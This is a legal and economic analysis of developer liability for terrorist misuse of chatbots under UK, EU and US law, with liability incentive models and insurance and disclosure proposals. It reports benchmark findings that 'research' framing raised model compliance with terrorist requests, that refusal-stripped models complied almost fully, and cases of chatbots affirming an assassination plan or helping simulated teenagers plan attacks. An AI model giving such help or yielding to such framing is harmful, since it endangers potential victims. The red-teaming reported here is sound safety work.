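Hall became interested in chatbots' creators after experimenting on Character.AI, where users can design their own characters. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) describes the experiments, which included a chatbot Hall made to imitate Osama bin Laden. Hall reported that ready-made terrorist chatbots were available and "willing to promote terrorism", but that the output depended overwhelmingly on what the user asked, and he wrote that even a bin Laden chatbot will supply a recipe for lemon sponge. His experiments showed that users could easily find or make such a chatbot, but did not show whether one could turn a user into a terrorist.

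In his report, Hall calls generative AI a "wicked child", capable of harm but not legally responsible for it, so a prosecutor has to find a person who is. Hall doubts that anyone who trained or distributed a model is the "publisher" of its answers under section 1. He cites *Metropolitan International Schools v. Designtechnica*, a 2009 libel case in which an English judge held that Google did not publish the snippets of text in its search results.

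That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model composes its answers instead of quoting web pages. A court might well decide that a company publishes the text its own servers generate and send. Even then, Section 1 would not apply to a private conversation, because one user is not the public.

Section 2 doesn't require a public audience, and it covers services that help people obtain terrorist publications. Hall takes this to mean publications that already exist, not text that a service creates on request. A prosecutor could reply that the section also covers transmitting a publication electronically, which a chatbot's servers arguably do. If a court agreed, a developer that had seen its model help attackers and hadn't fixed the fault could be liable, because it might have been reckless. Hall's reading fits the section better, since the section's other verbs, such as "sell" and "lend",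 suggest a finished work passing from one person to another. No British court appears to have decided the point.

Hall calls a conversation between one user and a chatbot a "closed loop". Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise". A friend who wrote that might have been prosecuted. But encouraging a chatbot to commit terrorism is not an offense, and when a chatbot encourages a user, no human being has encouraged him. Chail went to prison for nine years for treason because of what he did and planned. The closed loop also protects the chatbot's designer, who can't be guilty of helping a user commit an encouragement offense if the user hasn't committed one.

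The result could differ if a chatbot posted in a group where many people could read it. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the person prompting it foresaw roughly what it would write, which Hall considers very difficult.

### When the answer helps with an attack

Hall found fewer gaps where a model gives operational help, because other British offenses cover preparation for terrorism very broadly. Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to do anything in preparation for terrorism, whether the person intends to commit it or to help someone else commit it. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A person who builds a model intending terrorists to use it to plan attacks would commit this offense before anyone used it.

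Section 58 could apply even without that intention. Hall argues that a model specially adapted to provide attack plans is information useful to terrorists, so possessing it could be a crime. Possession is easier to prove for someone who has downloaded the weights than for someone who uses the model through a website. On this view, a British hobbyist could go to prison for keeping a downloaded bomb-making model out of curiosity.

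The Serious Crime Act 2007, a complicated and seldom-used law against encouraging or assisting crime, poses a greater legal risk to the developer of an ordinary model. It applies even if the crime never happens. A defendant can be guilty if he intends to assist a crime, or if he believes that someone will commit it and that his act will help. Parliament excluded sections 1, 2 and 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 from liability based on belief, but not section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which covers collecting or possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Someone who makes a model for writing bomb manuals, believing that a user will obtain a manual from it, can therefore be guilty without wanting anyone to have one.

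The 2007 law also treats failing to carry out a legal duty as an act. Hall considered whether a developer who knows that people are misusing its model has a duty to stop them. English law imposes a duty to act on people who create physical dangers. In *R v. Miller* (1983), a squatter woke to find that his cigarette had set his mattress smoldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. Hall found no case that extended this duty to a danger created by speech, and thought it "highly doubtful" that a developer had a duty to stop misuse.

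### Hall's proposal and the government's reply

Hall considered a new offense of making or supplying a terrorist chatbot, modeled on the law against hacking tools. Prosecutors wouldn't have to link the maker to any user. He decided that basing the offense on the maker's intention would go too far. Under English law, a jury may find that a person intended a result if he knew it was virtually certain. The makers of general-purpose models and word processors may both be virtually certain that some of their many users will produce terrorist content.

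An offense limited to models designed to produce terrorist content would avoid that problem, but such a narrow design would be very hard to prove because the law covers only a small part of what terrorists write. Hall instead recommended that the government consider banning the creation or possession of programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred, which he thought would cover most terrorist propaganda. His proposal would not apply to developers of general-purpose chatbots.

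As Home Secretary, Mahmood (2025) wrote in *Response to the 2023 annual report* that existing law generally covers the deliberate use of AI for terrorism. She accepted that the law is hard to apply to developers and data engineers, and agreed to include Hall's recommendation in the government's wider plans for AI legislation.

Parliament has since acted mainly on other harms. On March 18, 2026, the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred regulation. The resulting law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, received royal assent on April 29. The law firm Wiggin reports that it includes a chatbot offense, but Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* lists new offenses only for tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material.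 Osborne Clarke's account is more likely to be correct because the government opposed the Lords' amendments.

The government also asked Hall to review section 1, including how it "can and should operate in the online environment". According to the reviewer's website, Rupert Jones is Hall's successor from November 2026. No outcome of the review appears to have been published by early December.

### The Online Safety Act

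Britain's main law on harmful online content, the Online Safety Act 2023, requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material, including terrorist content. It covers search engines and services where users share content with each other. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains that standalone chatbots don't clearly belong to either group. A chatbot that searches the live web may count as a search service, and the Act may also cover one that lets users share their characters or conversations. It probably doesn't cover a private conversation with a model that draws only on its training.

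When a bot posts content, the relevant state of mind under the Act is that of the person "who may be assumed to control the bot". Hall objects that the Act doesn't define control. The controller of a character on a chatbot platform could be the user, the character's designer or the company that runs the model.

The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI to commit or facilitate priority offenses, which include terrorism. Companies that break the extended rules could be fined up to 10 percent of global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. In *Round 2* (2026), a note on the proposal, Hall warned that the power was wide enough to create new crimes, and that members of Parliament could accept or reject each set of rules but not amend it. He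 added that the power does not itself outlaw terrorist AI tools.

Ministers started the process of using it on December 8, 2026, by opening a seven-week consultation on bringing more chatbots under the Act, which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals cover conversational AI, media generators and coding tools, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). If Parliament agrees, a developer could be fined for weak safeguards without anyone proving who published an answer. New duties might also supply what Hall found missing in the *Miller* argument, though prosecutors would still need to prove intent or belief.

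### The European Union

European Union law on terrorism comes mostly from a 2017 directive, which requires member states to criminalize certain acts but leaves them to write the offenses. One of these acts is public provocation, which means distributing a message to the public that advocates terrorism, directly or by glorifying it, and so creates a danger that someone will commit it. The offender must intend to incite terrorism. Recklessness isn't enough under the directive, although a member state may adopt a stricter law. A chatbot's private answer isn't public provocation, both because it doesn't reach the public and because nobody at the company intends to incite anyone.

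The training offense fits a model's private answers better because it covers instructing even one person in making or using explosives, firearms or other weapons, or in other specific methods. But the instructor must provide the skills for the purpose of terrorism and know that the person intends to use them for that purpose. A developer that doesn't know of the user has neither the required purpose nor the required knowledge.

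The user can still be guilty of *receiving* training, because the directive's preamble includes online self-study done in order to commit terrorism. Hall doubts that the British version of this offense covers a person who teaches himself with a general-purpose chatbot, since no other person has trained him.

A 2021 EU regulation requires hosting services to remove terrorist content, or block access to it, within one hour of an official order. Companies that systematically fail to do so risk fines of up to 4 percent of global turnover. The regulation covers material that a user supplies and the service stores and spreads to the public. It would apply to a chatbot's bomb recipe that someone posted on a forum, but not to the chatbot's original answer. An order to remove that answer would also come too late, because the user would already have read it.

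The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, may matter more in the *flagged user* case. Article 18 requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even if that information isn't public. It is unsettled whether a chatbot company "hosts" the messages and files users send it. If it does, European law already imposes the kind of duty the Tumbler Ridge families are asking an American court to recognize.

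The AI Act regulates developers directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the largest models exceed that threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks to public safety. They must also secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same duties.

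The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death, among other harms, so a developer might have to report a fatal attack planned with its chatbot. But the duties on risk mainly concern large-scale harm. The Act's code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk that developers must always assess, and doesn't mention shootings or ordinary bombs.

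### The same two cases in Europe

In the *unknown user* case, the developer would probably not be convicted in Britain, the EU or the United States. The EU offenses and most American charges would fail because the developer lacked intent. In Britain, charges under sections 1 and 2 would fail because the developer's conduct falls outside those offenses, regardless of what it knew.

The Serious Crime Act offence based on belief leaves more doubt. A developer with hundreds of millions of users may well believe that somebody will use its model to obtain a bomb recipe, which is a crime under section 58. Under American material support law, that kind of statistical knowledge isn't enough. Hall thought such a belief would be hard to prove unless the model was specially adapted, but when he wrote, he knew of only one case, Chail's, in which a chatbot had apparently discussed an attack plan. Attackers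 have since consulted chatbots in several plots, so developers would find it harder to deny the belief. If prosecutors proved it, the developer would have to rely on the Act's defense for people who acted reasonably, and point to its safeguards and its model's lawful uses. British prosecutors have shown no sign of bringing such a case.

Regulatory action is a more realistic risk for developers than prosecution for terrorism. A European developer whose model helped an attacker could be fined under the AI Act for poor testing even if it had committed no terrorism offense. The United States has no equivalent federal regime and relies more on lawsuits by victims.

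The developer of a model purpose-built for planning attacks would be guilty almost everywhere. Britain is the strictest, because prosecutors could charge the developer with preparing terrorist acts without identifying a buyer or a planned attack, and could charge a customer merely for possessing the model. An EU prosecutor would need evidence, which might come from the developer's advertising, that the developer knew what its customers intended. American prosecutors could use the law on bomb-making instructions, but for other kinds of attack they would have to show that the planned crime was on the federal list of terrorist crimes or rely on state law.

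If a model only writes propaganda, liability depends more on whether the text reaches the public than on which country's law applies. Text written in a private conversation would probably fall outside the British and EU terrorism offences because it isn't addressed to the public, and in the United States the First Amendment would probably protect the developer. A user who posts the same text publicly may be guilty in Britain if he was merely reckless, and in the EU if he meant to incite terrorism. In the United States he would usually be free to post it.

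## How liability changes spending on safety

The United States has no federal regulator like Europe's, so American law affects a developer's spending on safety mainly through what the developer expects to lose after an attack. That expected loss can be small even when the danger is large, and under some legal rules it increases when the developer takes more care.

### The company's calculation

Economists commonly assume that a company chooses its safety spending, *x*, to make the following total as small as possible:

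*x* + *q* · *p*(*x*) · min(*L*, *A*)

If a company spends *x* on safety, *p*(*x*) is the chance that its product contributes to a serious harm in a given year, which falls as spending rises. *L* is the resulting loss, and *q* is the chance that a court makes the company pay if the harm happens. The most the company can lose is *A*, its assets plus any insurance. The best level of spending for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) · *L*. The company has a financial reason to spend less than that whenever it might escape liability (*q* < 1) or the loss exceeds its assets and insurance (*L* > *A*).

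Companies also spend on safety to protect their reputations, keep their staff, satisfy regulators and avoid contributing to deaths. The formula therefore shows the incentive that liability adds to those motives, not a company's total spending. It also leaves out prison sentences, which employees must serve themselves. The amounts in the illustrations below are invented.

### Illustration 1: a safeguard that doesn't pay

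Suppose a $20 million safeguard cuts the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.5%, and the attack would cause a loss of $10 billion. Society's expected loss falls from $100 million to $50 million, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But if *q* is 0.2, the company's expected payments fall by only $10 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Buying it would save the company money only if *q* were above 0.4.

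A low *q* is realistic for chatbots. Victims may have no record of what the model wrote, and a court may find that the attacker would have succeeded without it. Terrorism and complicity laws also require knowledge or intent that a developer rarely has.

Higher damages can make up for a low chance of paying them. The Anti-Terrorism Act's triple damages would raise the company's saving from $10 million to $30 million, enough to justify the safeguard, if the company could pay a $30 billion judgment. However, few of the known chatbot attacks fall under that Act.

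### Illustration 2: a loss larger than the company

Suppose a disaster, such as an engineered disease, could cause $500 billion in losses, and the company has $100 billion. A $100 million safeguard would cut the chance of the disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. That reduces society's expected loss by $250 million. The company can't lose more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss falls by at most $50 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, even if it is certain to be liable.

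Tripling the damages wouldn't give a company more reason to spend on safety if the original damages would already take everything it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. The problem is worst for the disasters that people most want developers to prevent.

### Illustration 3: monitoring that raises the bill

A company with no monitoring considers reading suspicious conversations and banning dangerous users. The possible loss is again $10 billion.

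| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 1% | 0.5% |
| Society's expected loss | $100 million | $50 million |
| Chance that the company has to pay for an attack | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Company's expected liability | $2 million | $15 million |

Monitoring halves the number of attacks but adds $13 million to the company's expected liability, and the company also has to pay the reviewers' salaries. Because monitoring halves *p*, it reduces expected liability only if *q* less than doubles, and here *q* rises fifteenfold.

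Monitoring increases a developer's liability under rules that depend on what the developer knew. Some attackers will get through even after an employee has read their conversations, and the victims can then cite the flag, its date and the company's decision, as the Tumbler Ridge families do. Without monitoring, the developer would not have known about any of these attackers.

The company might avoid the penalty by acting firmly on what it finds. If bans and police reports kept *q* down to 0.03, its expected liability would be $1.5 million, less than before it started looking. In that sense, the law penalizes companies that look and then fail to act. But reviewers will sometimes misjudge a user, and a company deciding whether to hire them has to allow for those mistakes.

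The doctrine of willful blindness partly corrects this problem by raising the risk of not monitoring. If *q* without monitoring rose from 0.02 to 0.15, expected liability would be the same with or without monitoring, and above 0.15 it would be lower with monitoring. But the doctrine could apply only to a company that stopped monitoring because of what the monitoring kept finding, not to one that never monitored.

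Negligence law can hold a company liable for failing to install a monitoring system. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that would cost less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under that test, a company that refused to spend $20 million on monitoring to prevent $50 million of expected harm would be negligent. A company that monitored competently wouldn't be negligent, even if an attacker occasionally got past its reviewers.

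In practice, this correction is also incomplete. Courts haven't settled whether developers owe a duty to strangers whom their users attack. Plaintiffs must also show that monitoring would have stopped the particular attacker, which is difficult if the company kept no record of what it might have noticed. And a jury will hear far more about the one warning that reviewers misjudged than about the thousands they handled well.

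### Removing too much

Once a company starts looking for misuse, the cheapest way to reduce its legal risk is often to delete content, refuse requests or ban users. Social media companies have done this under the material support law, although no prosecutor has charged any of them with violating it. Douek argues that the law's vagueness is enough to make them remove lawful speech.

Her clearest example is Zoom, which shut down several events featuring Leila Khaled, an activist associated with the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, a designated organization. Zoom did this even though its representatives said that the law was "not horribly clear" and that liability would depend on an aggressive reading of it. Facebook and YouTube also took down a livestream featuring Khaled, citing their own rules instead.

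Even platforms that advertise their tolerance for offensive speech restrict terrorist content. Rumble, a video site, bans material that supports organizations designated by the United States or Canada. Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, tells users that the law requires it to exclude posts by terrorist organizations. Worries about advertisers can't easily explain these rules, because both sites allow so much other offensive material.

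Excessive removal of content mainly harms users. An automated YouTube tool for removing terrorist propaganda deleted hundreds of thousands of videos documenting human rights abuses in places such as Syria. In 2021 Facebook removed references to Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem because it confused the mosque's name with that of a designated group. A review commissioned by Meta, Facebook's owner, found unintentional bias affecting Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, and attributed it partly to how Meta interpreted its duties under the material support law.

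Douek concedes that the platforms' behavior is "somewhat overdetermined", because advertisers, users and politicians all wanted terrorist content gone. The Syrian and Al-Aqsa removals are also clearer evidence of blunt automated tools than of fear of prosecution. Zoom's explanation and the Meta review are better evidence because they link decisions directly to the law.

Platforms reacted this strongly to a small legal risk because they lose almost nothing by removing a post. AI developers have a similar incentive to have their chatbots refuse doubtful requests, though they may lose paying customers if the chatbots keep refusing.

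### How models answer would-be attackers

Existing legal risks haven't made chatbots uniformly cautious. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test of 27 leading models on almost 2,500 prompts drawn from real terrorist uses. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search. The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content.

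When testers presented the same requests as "research", models complied with 42% of them, up from 17%. Two open models modified to remove their refusals complied with 89% and 100% of requests. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on the benchmark's pilot run, also found meaningful help in almost a third of responses.

Legal risk seems to explain these results only partly, because models didn't consistently refuse more often where the criminal law is stricter. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, which are covered by section 842(p), the federal law on bomb-making instructions, and only about a third of requests about buying firearms, which that law doesn't cover. But the refusal rate was just as low for improvised chemical weapons, which it does cover. Tech Against Terrorism advises developers to extend refusal training beyond the most recognizable threats, which suggests a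 simpler explanation, that models have mainly been trained to refuse requests about those threats.

The law also seems unlikely to explain the differences between companies. The models ranked safest were Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind, while two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom. American law doesn't treat these developers differently enough to account for that order, and their training choices probably matter more.

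The test used single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 terrorist uses that the group has identified, so the group regards its results as a minimum. The group also offers to help developers with testing, so it has an interest in finding that they need it. Every prompt came from a terrorist use, so the results don't show how often the safest models refuse harmless questions.

### What OpenAI changed, and when

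Another way to look for an effect of liability is to examine when OpenAI made its changes. In June 2025, when it banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, the company referred users to the police only if it saw credible and imminent planning. It later made the criteria more flexible, so a referral no longer requires the user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) told Canada's AI minister on February 26 that the company would have referred the banned account under the new criteria.

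Work on those criteria had begun "several months" earlier, apparently before the shooting on February 10. The Tumbler Ridge suits, which began on April 29, can't have caused that work. Other suits might have contributed, since the Raine family had already sued OpenAI over their son's suicide.

In the February letter, OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems. O'Leary linked these commitments to a meeting with Canadian ministers two days earlier and didn't mention liability. The government had threatened to legislate unless OpenAI made changes, according to a headline in The Logic, a Canadian business publication, and that threat is a more obvious explanation for the promises than liability.

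OpenAI publicly described its violence policies on April 28, a week after Florida announced its criminal investigation and a day before the first Tumbler Ridge suits. The timing suggests the company may have been responding to legal pressure, but the statement had the same referral criteria as the February letter, and the company didn't mention any legal proceedings.

OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT on October 30, while it was defending suits over both shootings. ChatGPT is due to give all users less detail about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators, even where other websites give the same facts. According to Constantin, it will no longer reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got his weapons. Teenagers will lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Liability could well have contributed, but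 so could press coverage, parents and politicians.

Publicity alone can prompt AI developers to respond. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, eight of ten chatbots helped simulated teenagers plan attacks. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems, while Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models with better safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

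No public evidence shows that liability caused any particular change at an AI developer. Internal messages linking a safeguard to a lawsuit would help show this, but lawyers' advice is usually privileged, so the most revealing documents may never become public. It would also help to compare companies that victims have sued with similar companies they haven't, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

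Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, so that lawsuits don't discourage improvements. It should stop the Tumbler Ridge families from using the October changes that way. But the rule doesn't protect changes made before an injury. If OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria before the shooting, the families could ask why it didn't recheck the accounts it had recently banned.

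### Whether referrals work

OpenAI's referrals have led to at least one arrest. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, and officers checked on the woman and arrested him. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

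The case shows that a referral can reach the police in time to protect an identifiable victim, though nobody can know whether the man would have killed her. Neither the case nor the total of more than 200 referrals that Rijo reported for the third quarter of 2026 shows how often referrals are right. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may give a better idea.

### Insurers pull back

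Insurance can give a company a financial reason to reduce a danger before anyone gets hurt. An insurer that inspects a developer's safeguards can charge lower premiums for better ones, so even a remote risk of a lawsuit affects what the developer pays each year. But insurers have been moving away from covering AI.

The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, drafted three exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), removes coverage for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusion would apply to a shooting planned with a chatbot if a court found that the injuries arose from the chatbot's help. It could affect a bank or shop that uses a chatbot as well as the developer.

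The exclusions are optional for insurers. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use them, but one of the people who wrote them didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and officers, which could leave an executive sued personally over a chatbot without coverage.

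Even the largest developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025). OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic both considered using investors' money to settle claims.

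Most AI litigation has concerned copyright, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors, so these exclusions aren't evidence that insurers fear claims over attacks in particular. Econofact attributes insurers' caution partly to a lack of reliable data on AI incidents. Data on attacks are especially scarce, since Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists just over 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help.

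Losing insurance coverage may give a rich developer more incentive to be careful, because it has to pay damages from its own funds. A small developer without insurance has fewer assets at risk, which also limits how much its victims can collect.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its model contributed to even if it had been careful. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities like blasting. Applying it to developers would bring *q* close to one in cases where victims could prove that the model contributed. The company in the first illustration would then buy the $20 million safeguard, because doing so would save it the full $50 million. Monitoring would also be worth its cost, because it would cut expected liability from $100 million to $50 million, and the company's liability would no longer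 depend on what it knew.

The main objection is that the developer would pay for the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose the $20 million safeguard also blocked harmless answers worth $40 million to users. Society would lose $10 million overall, but a strictly liable company would still buy the safeguard if the refusals cost it less than $30 million in lost sales. This over-refusal is the chatbot equivalent of deleting the Syrian videos. OpenAI's limits on details of past attacks could have a similar effect on historians, because the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking."

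Strict liability seems easier to justify for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic than for every chatbot that can answer a question about guns. But it also works least well for a pandemic, because the loss could exceed everything the developer owns.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed getting around that limit by letting courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that revealed a danger of catastrophe. Suppose a fault is 100 times as likely to cause a small accident as to cause the $500 billion disaster. Adding $4 billion to the damages for each small accident would make up, on average, for the $400 billion that the company couldn't pay after the disaster. But a jury would have to guess those odds, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages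 more than nine times the victim's actual loss will rarely be constitutional.

Legislators could instead require developers to carry insurance. In the second illustration, the $100 million safeguard would be worth buying only if the company had at least $100 billion of coverage on top of its own $100 billion, and the insurer cut the premium in return for the safeguard. No insurer is likely to offer that much coverage, so requiring it would amount to a ban unless the government shared the risk.

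Congress has shared risk with private insurers before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance for nuclear operators with government coverage for larger losses, up to a cap on liability. Amendments in 1975 required operators to contribute to a common fund after a serious accident. When insurers began excluding terrorism after September 11, 2001, Congress required them to offer coverage and promised to pay part of the largest losses. A similar arrangement for AI could keep coverage available, but taxpayers would bear some of the risk, and the price of insurance would no longer fully reflect the danger.

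Compulsory insurance would be hardest on small developers. A startup with $10 million can't lose more than that, so even if it were certain to be held liable for any harm it caused, halving a 1% risk of that harm would save it only $50,000 on average. Insurance would correct that weak incentive, but the premium might put the startup out of business. Exempting small companies would protect competition but leave out the developers whom lawsuits deter least.

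### A safe harbor for looking

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. A safe harbor for monitoring would address the third illustration. If *q* stayed at 0.02 after the company began reading suspicious conversations, its expected liability would fall from $2 million to $1 million.

Parts of such a rule already exist. Section 230 protects services that block objectionable material in good faith, which should help a service sued by a banned user but not one sued by that user's victims. Federal law also requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about and largely protects them from suits over those reports, but doesn't require them to search for it.

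OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the national tip line for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page. That is far more than its referrals over violence, but the legal difference may explain little of the gap, because software can match known abuse images automatically, whereas recognizing a threat usually takes judgment. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes updating state child exploitation laws in ways that encourage companies' safety work. The company doesn't appear to have proposed an equivalent safe harbor for reports of violence.

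Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could then read a credible plan and do nothing. A better rule would protect good-faith reports to the police and prevent plaintiffs from treating an automated flag as proof of knowledge. The company would still be liable if trained reviewers concluded that a threat was credible and their superiors ignored them. This rule would remove much of the legal risk that companies take on by monitoring users, without excusing what the Tumbler Ridge families allege.

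An AI developer that was immune from suits over its reports but liable for failing to report would have the same incentive as banks to report harmless customers. Banks must report suspicious transactions and are immune from suits over those reports, but they risk heavy fines for failing to report one. Banks and other businesses with the same duty, such as casinos and money transmitters, filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The economist Előd Takáts has shown that heavy fines can make reports less useful, because banks protect themselves by reporting harmless customers and investigators then can't find the important cases.

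Many of those reports would concern innocent people. Al-Sibai reported that users were angry when OpenAI disclosed that reviewers could refer them to the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says the company has also warned that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers arrived unannounced. The law firm that published that account represents families suing OpenAI, but the concern is fair. OpenAI does not refer users who talk only of harming themselves, out of a similar concern for privacy.

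Requiring monitoring could also weaken prosecutions. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and courts have generally accepted evidence from online services because the companies chose to search. If a law ordered developers to read users' conversations, defense lawyers would argue that the companies were acting for the government and needed a warrant. Even strong encouragement might raise this problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated railroads' drug tests as government searches even where federal rules merely authorized them. A safe harbor would therefore pose less risk to prosecutions if it protected companies that monitor but did not make monitoring a condition of protection from other claims.

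### Disclosure and SB 53

Disclosure laws require developers to publish their safety practices but do not determine who should pay for an attack. Publishing these practices makes it easier for insurers to price the risk and for plaintiffs to prove that a company broke its promises.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power, with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but victims of an attack can't sue under the law.

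SB 53 would have done little about the known attacks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must also come from particular sources, such as expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, or a model that escapes its developer's control. An ordinary shooting planned with a chatbot falls outside that definition. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. That monitoring would cover the models' behavior before release, not customers planning attacks.

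A disclosure law aimed at attacks could require developers to publish how many conversations their systems flag, how many users they ban or refer, and how many referrals prove mistaken. Those numbers would help insurers and courts judge what monitoring is reasonable, without exposing anyone's messages. Disclosure has a weakness similar to that of the knowledge rules, since a company that fears lawsuits may make fewer or vaguer promises. Requiring all developers to report the same figures would limit that problem.

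Publishing such counts would cost small developers less than buying billions of dollars of insurance. SB 53 exempts developers below its $500 million revenue threshold from most of its paperwork, but a small company can also fine-tune a model for a dangerous use. A rule based on both a model's capabilities and its developer's revenue would exempt fewer of the developers that have few assets to lose in a lawsuit.
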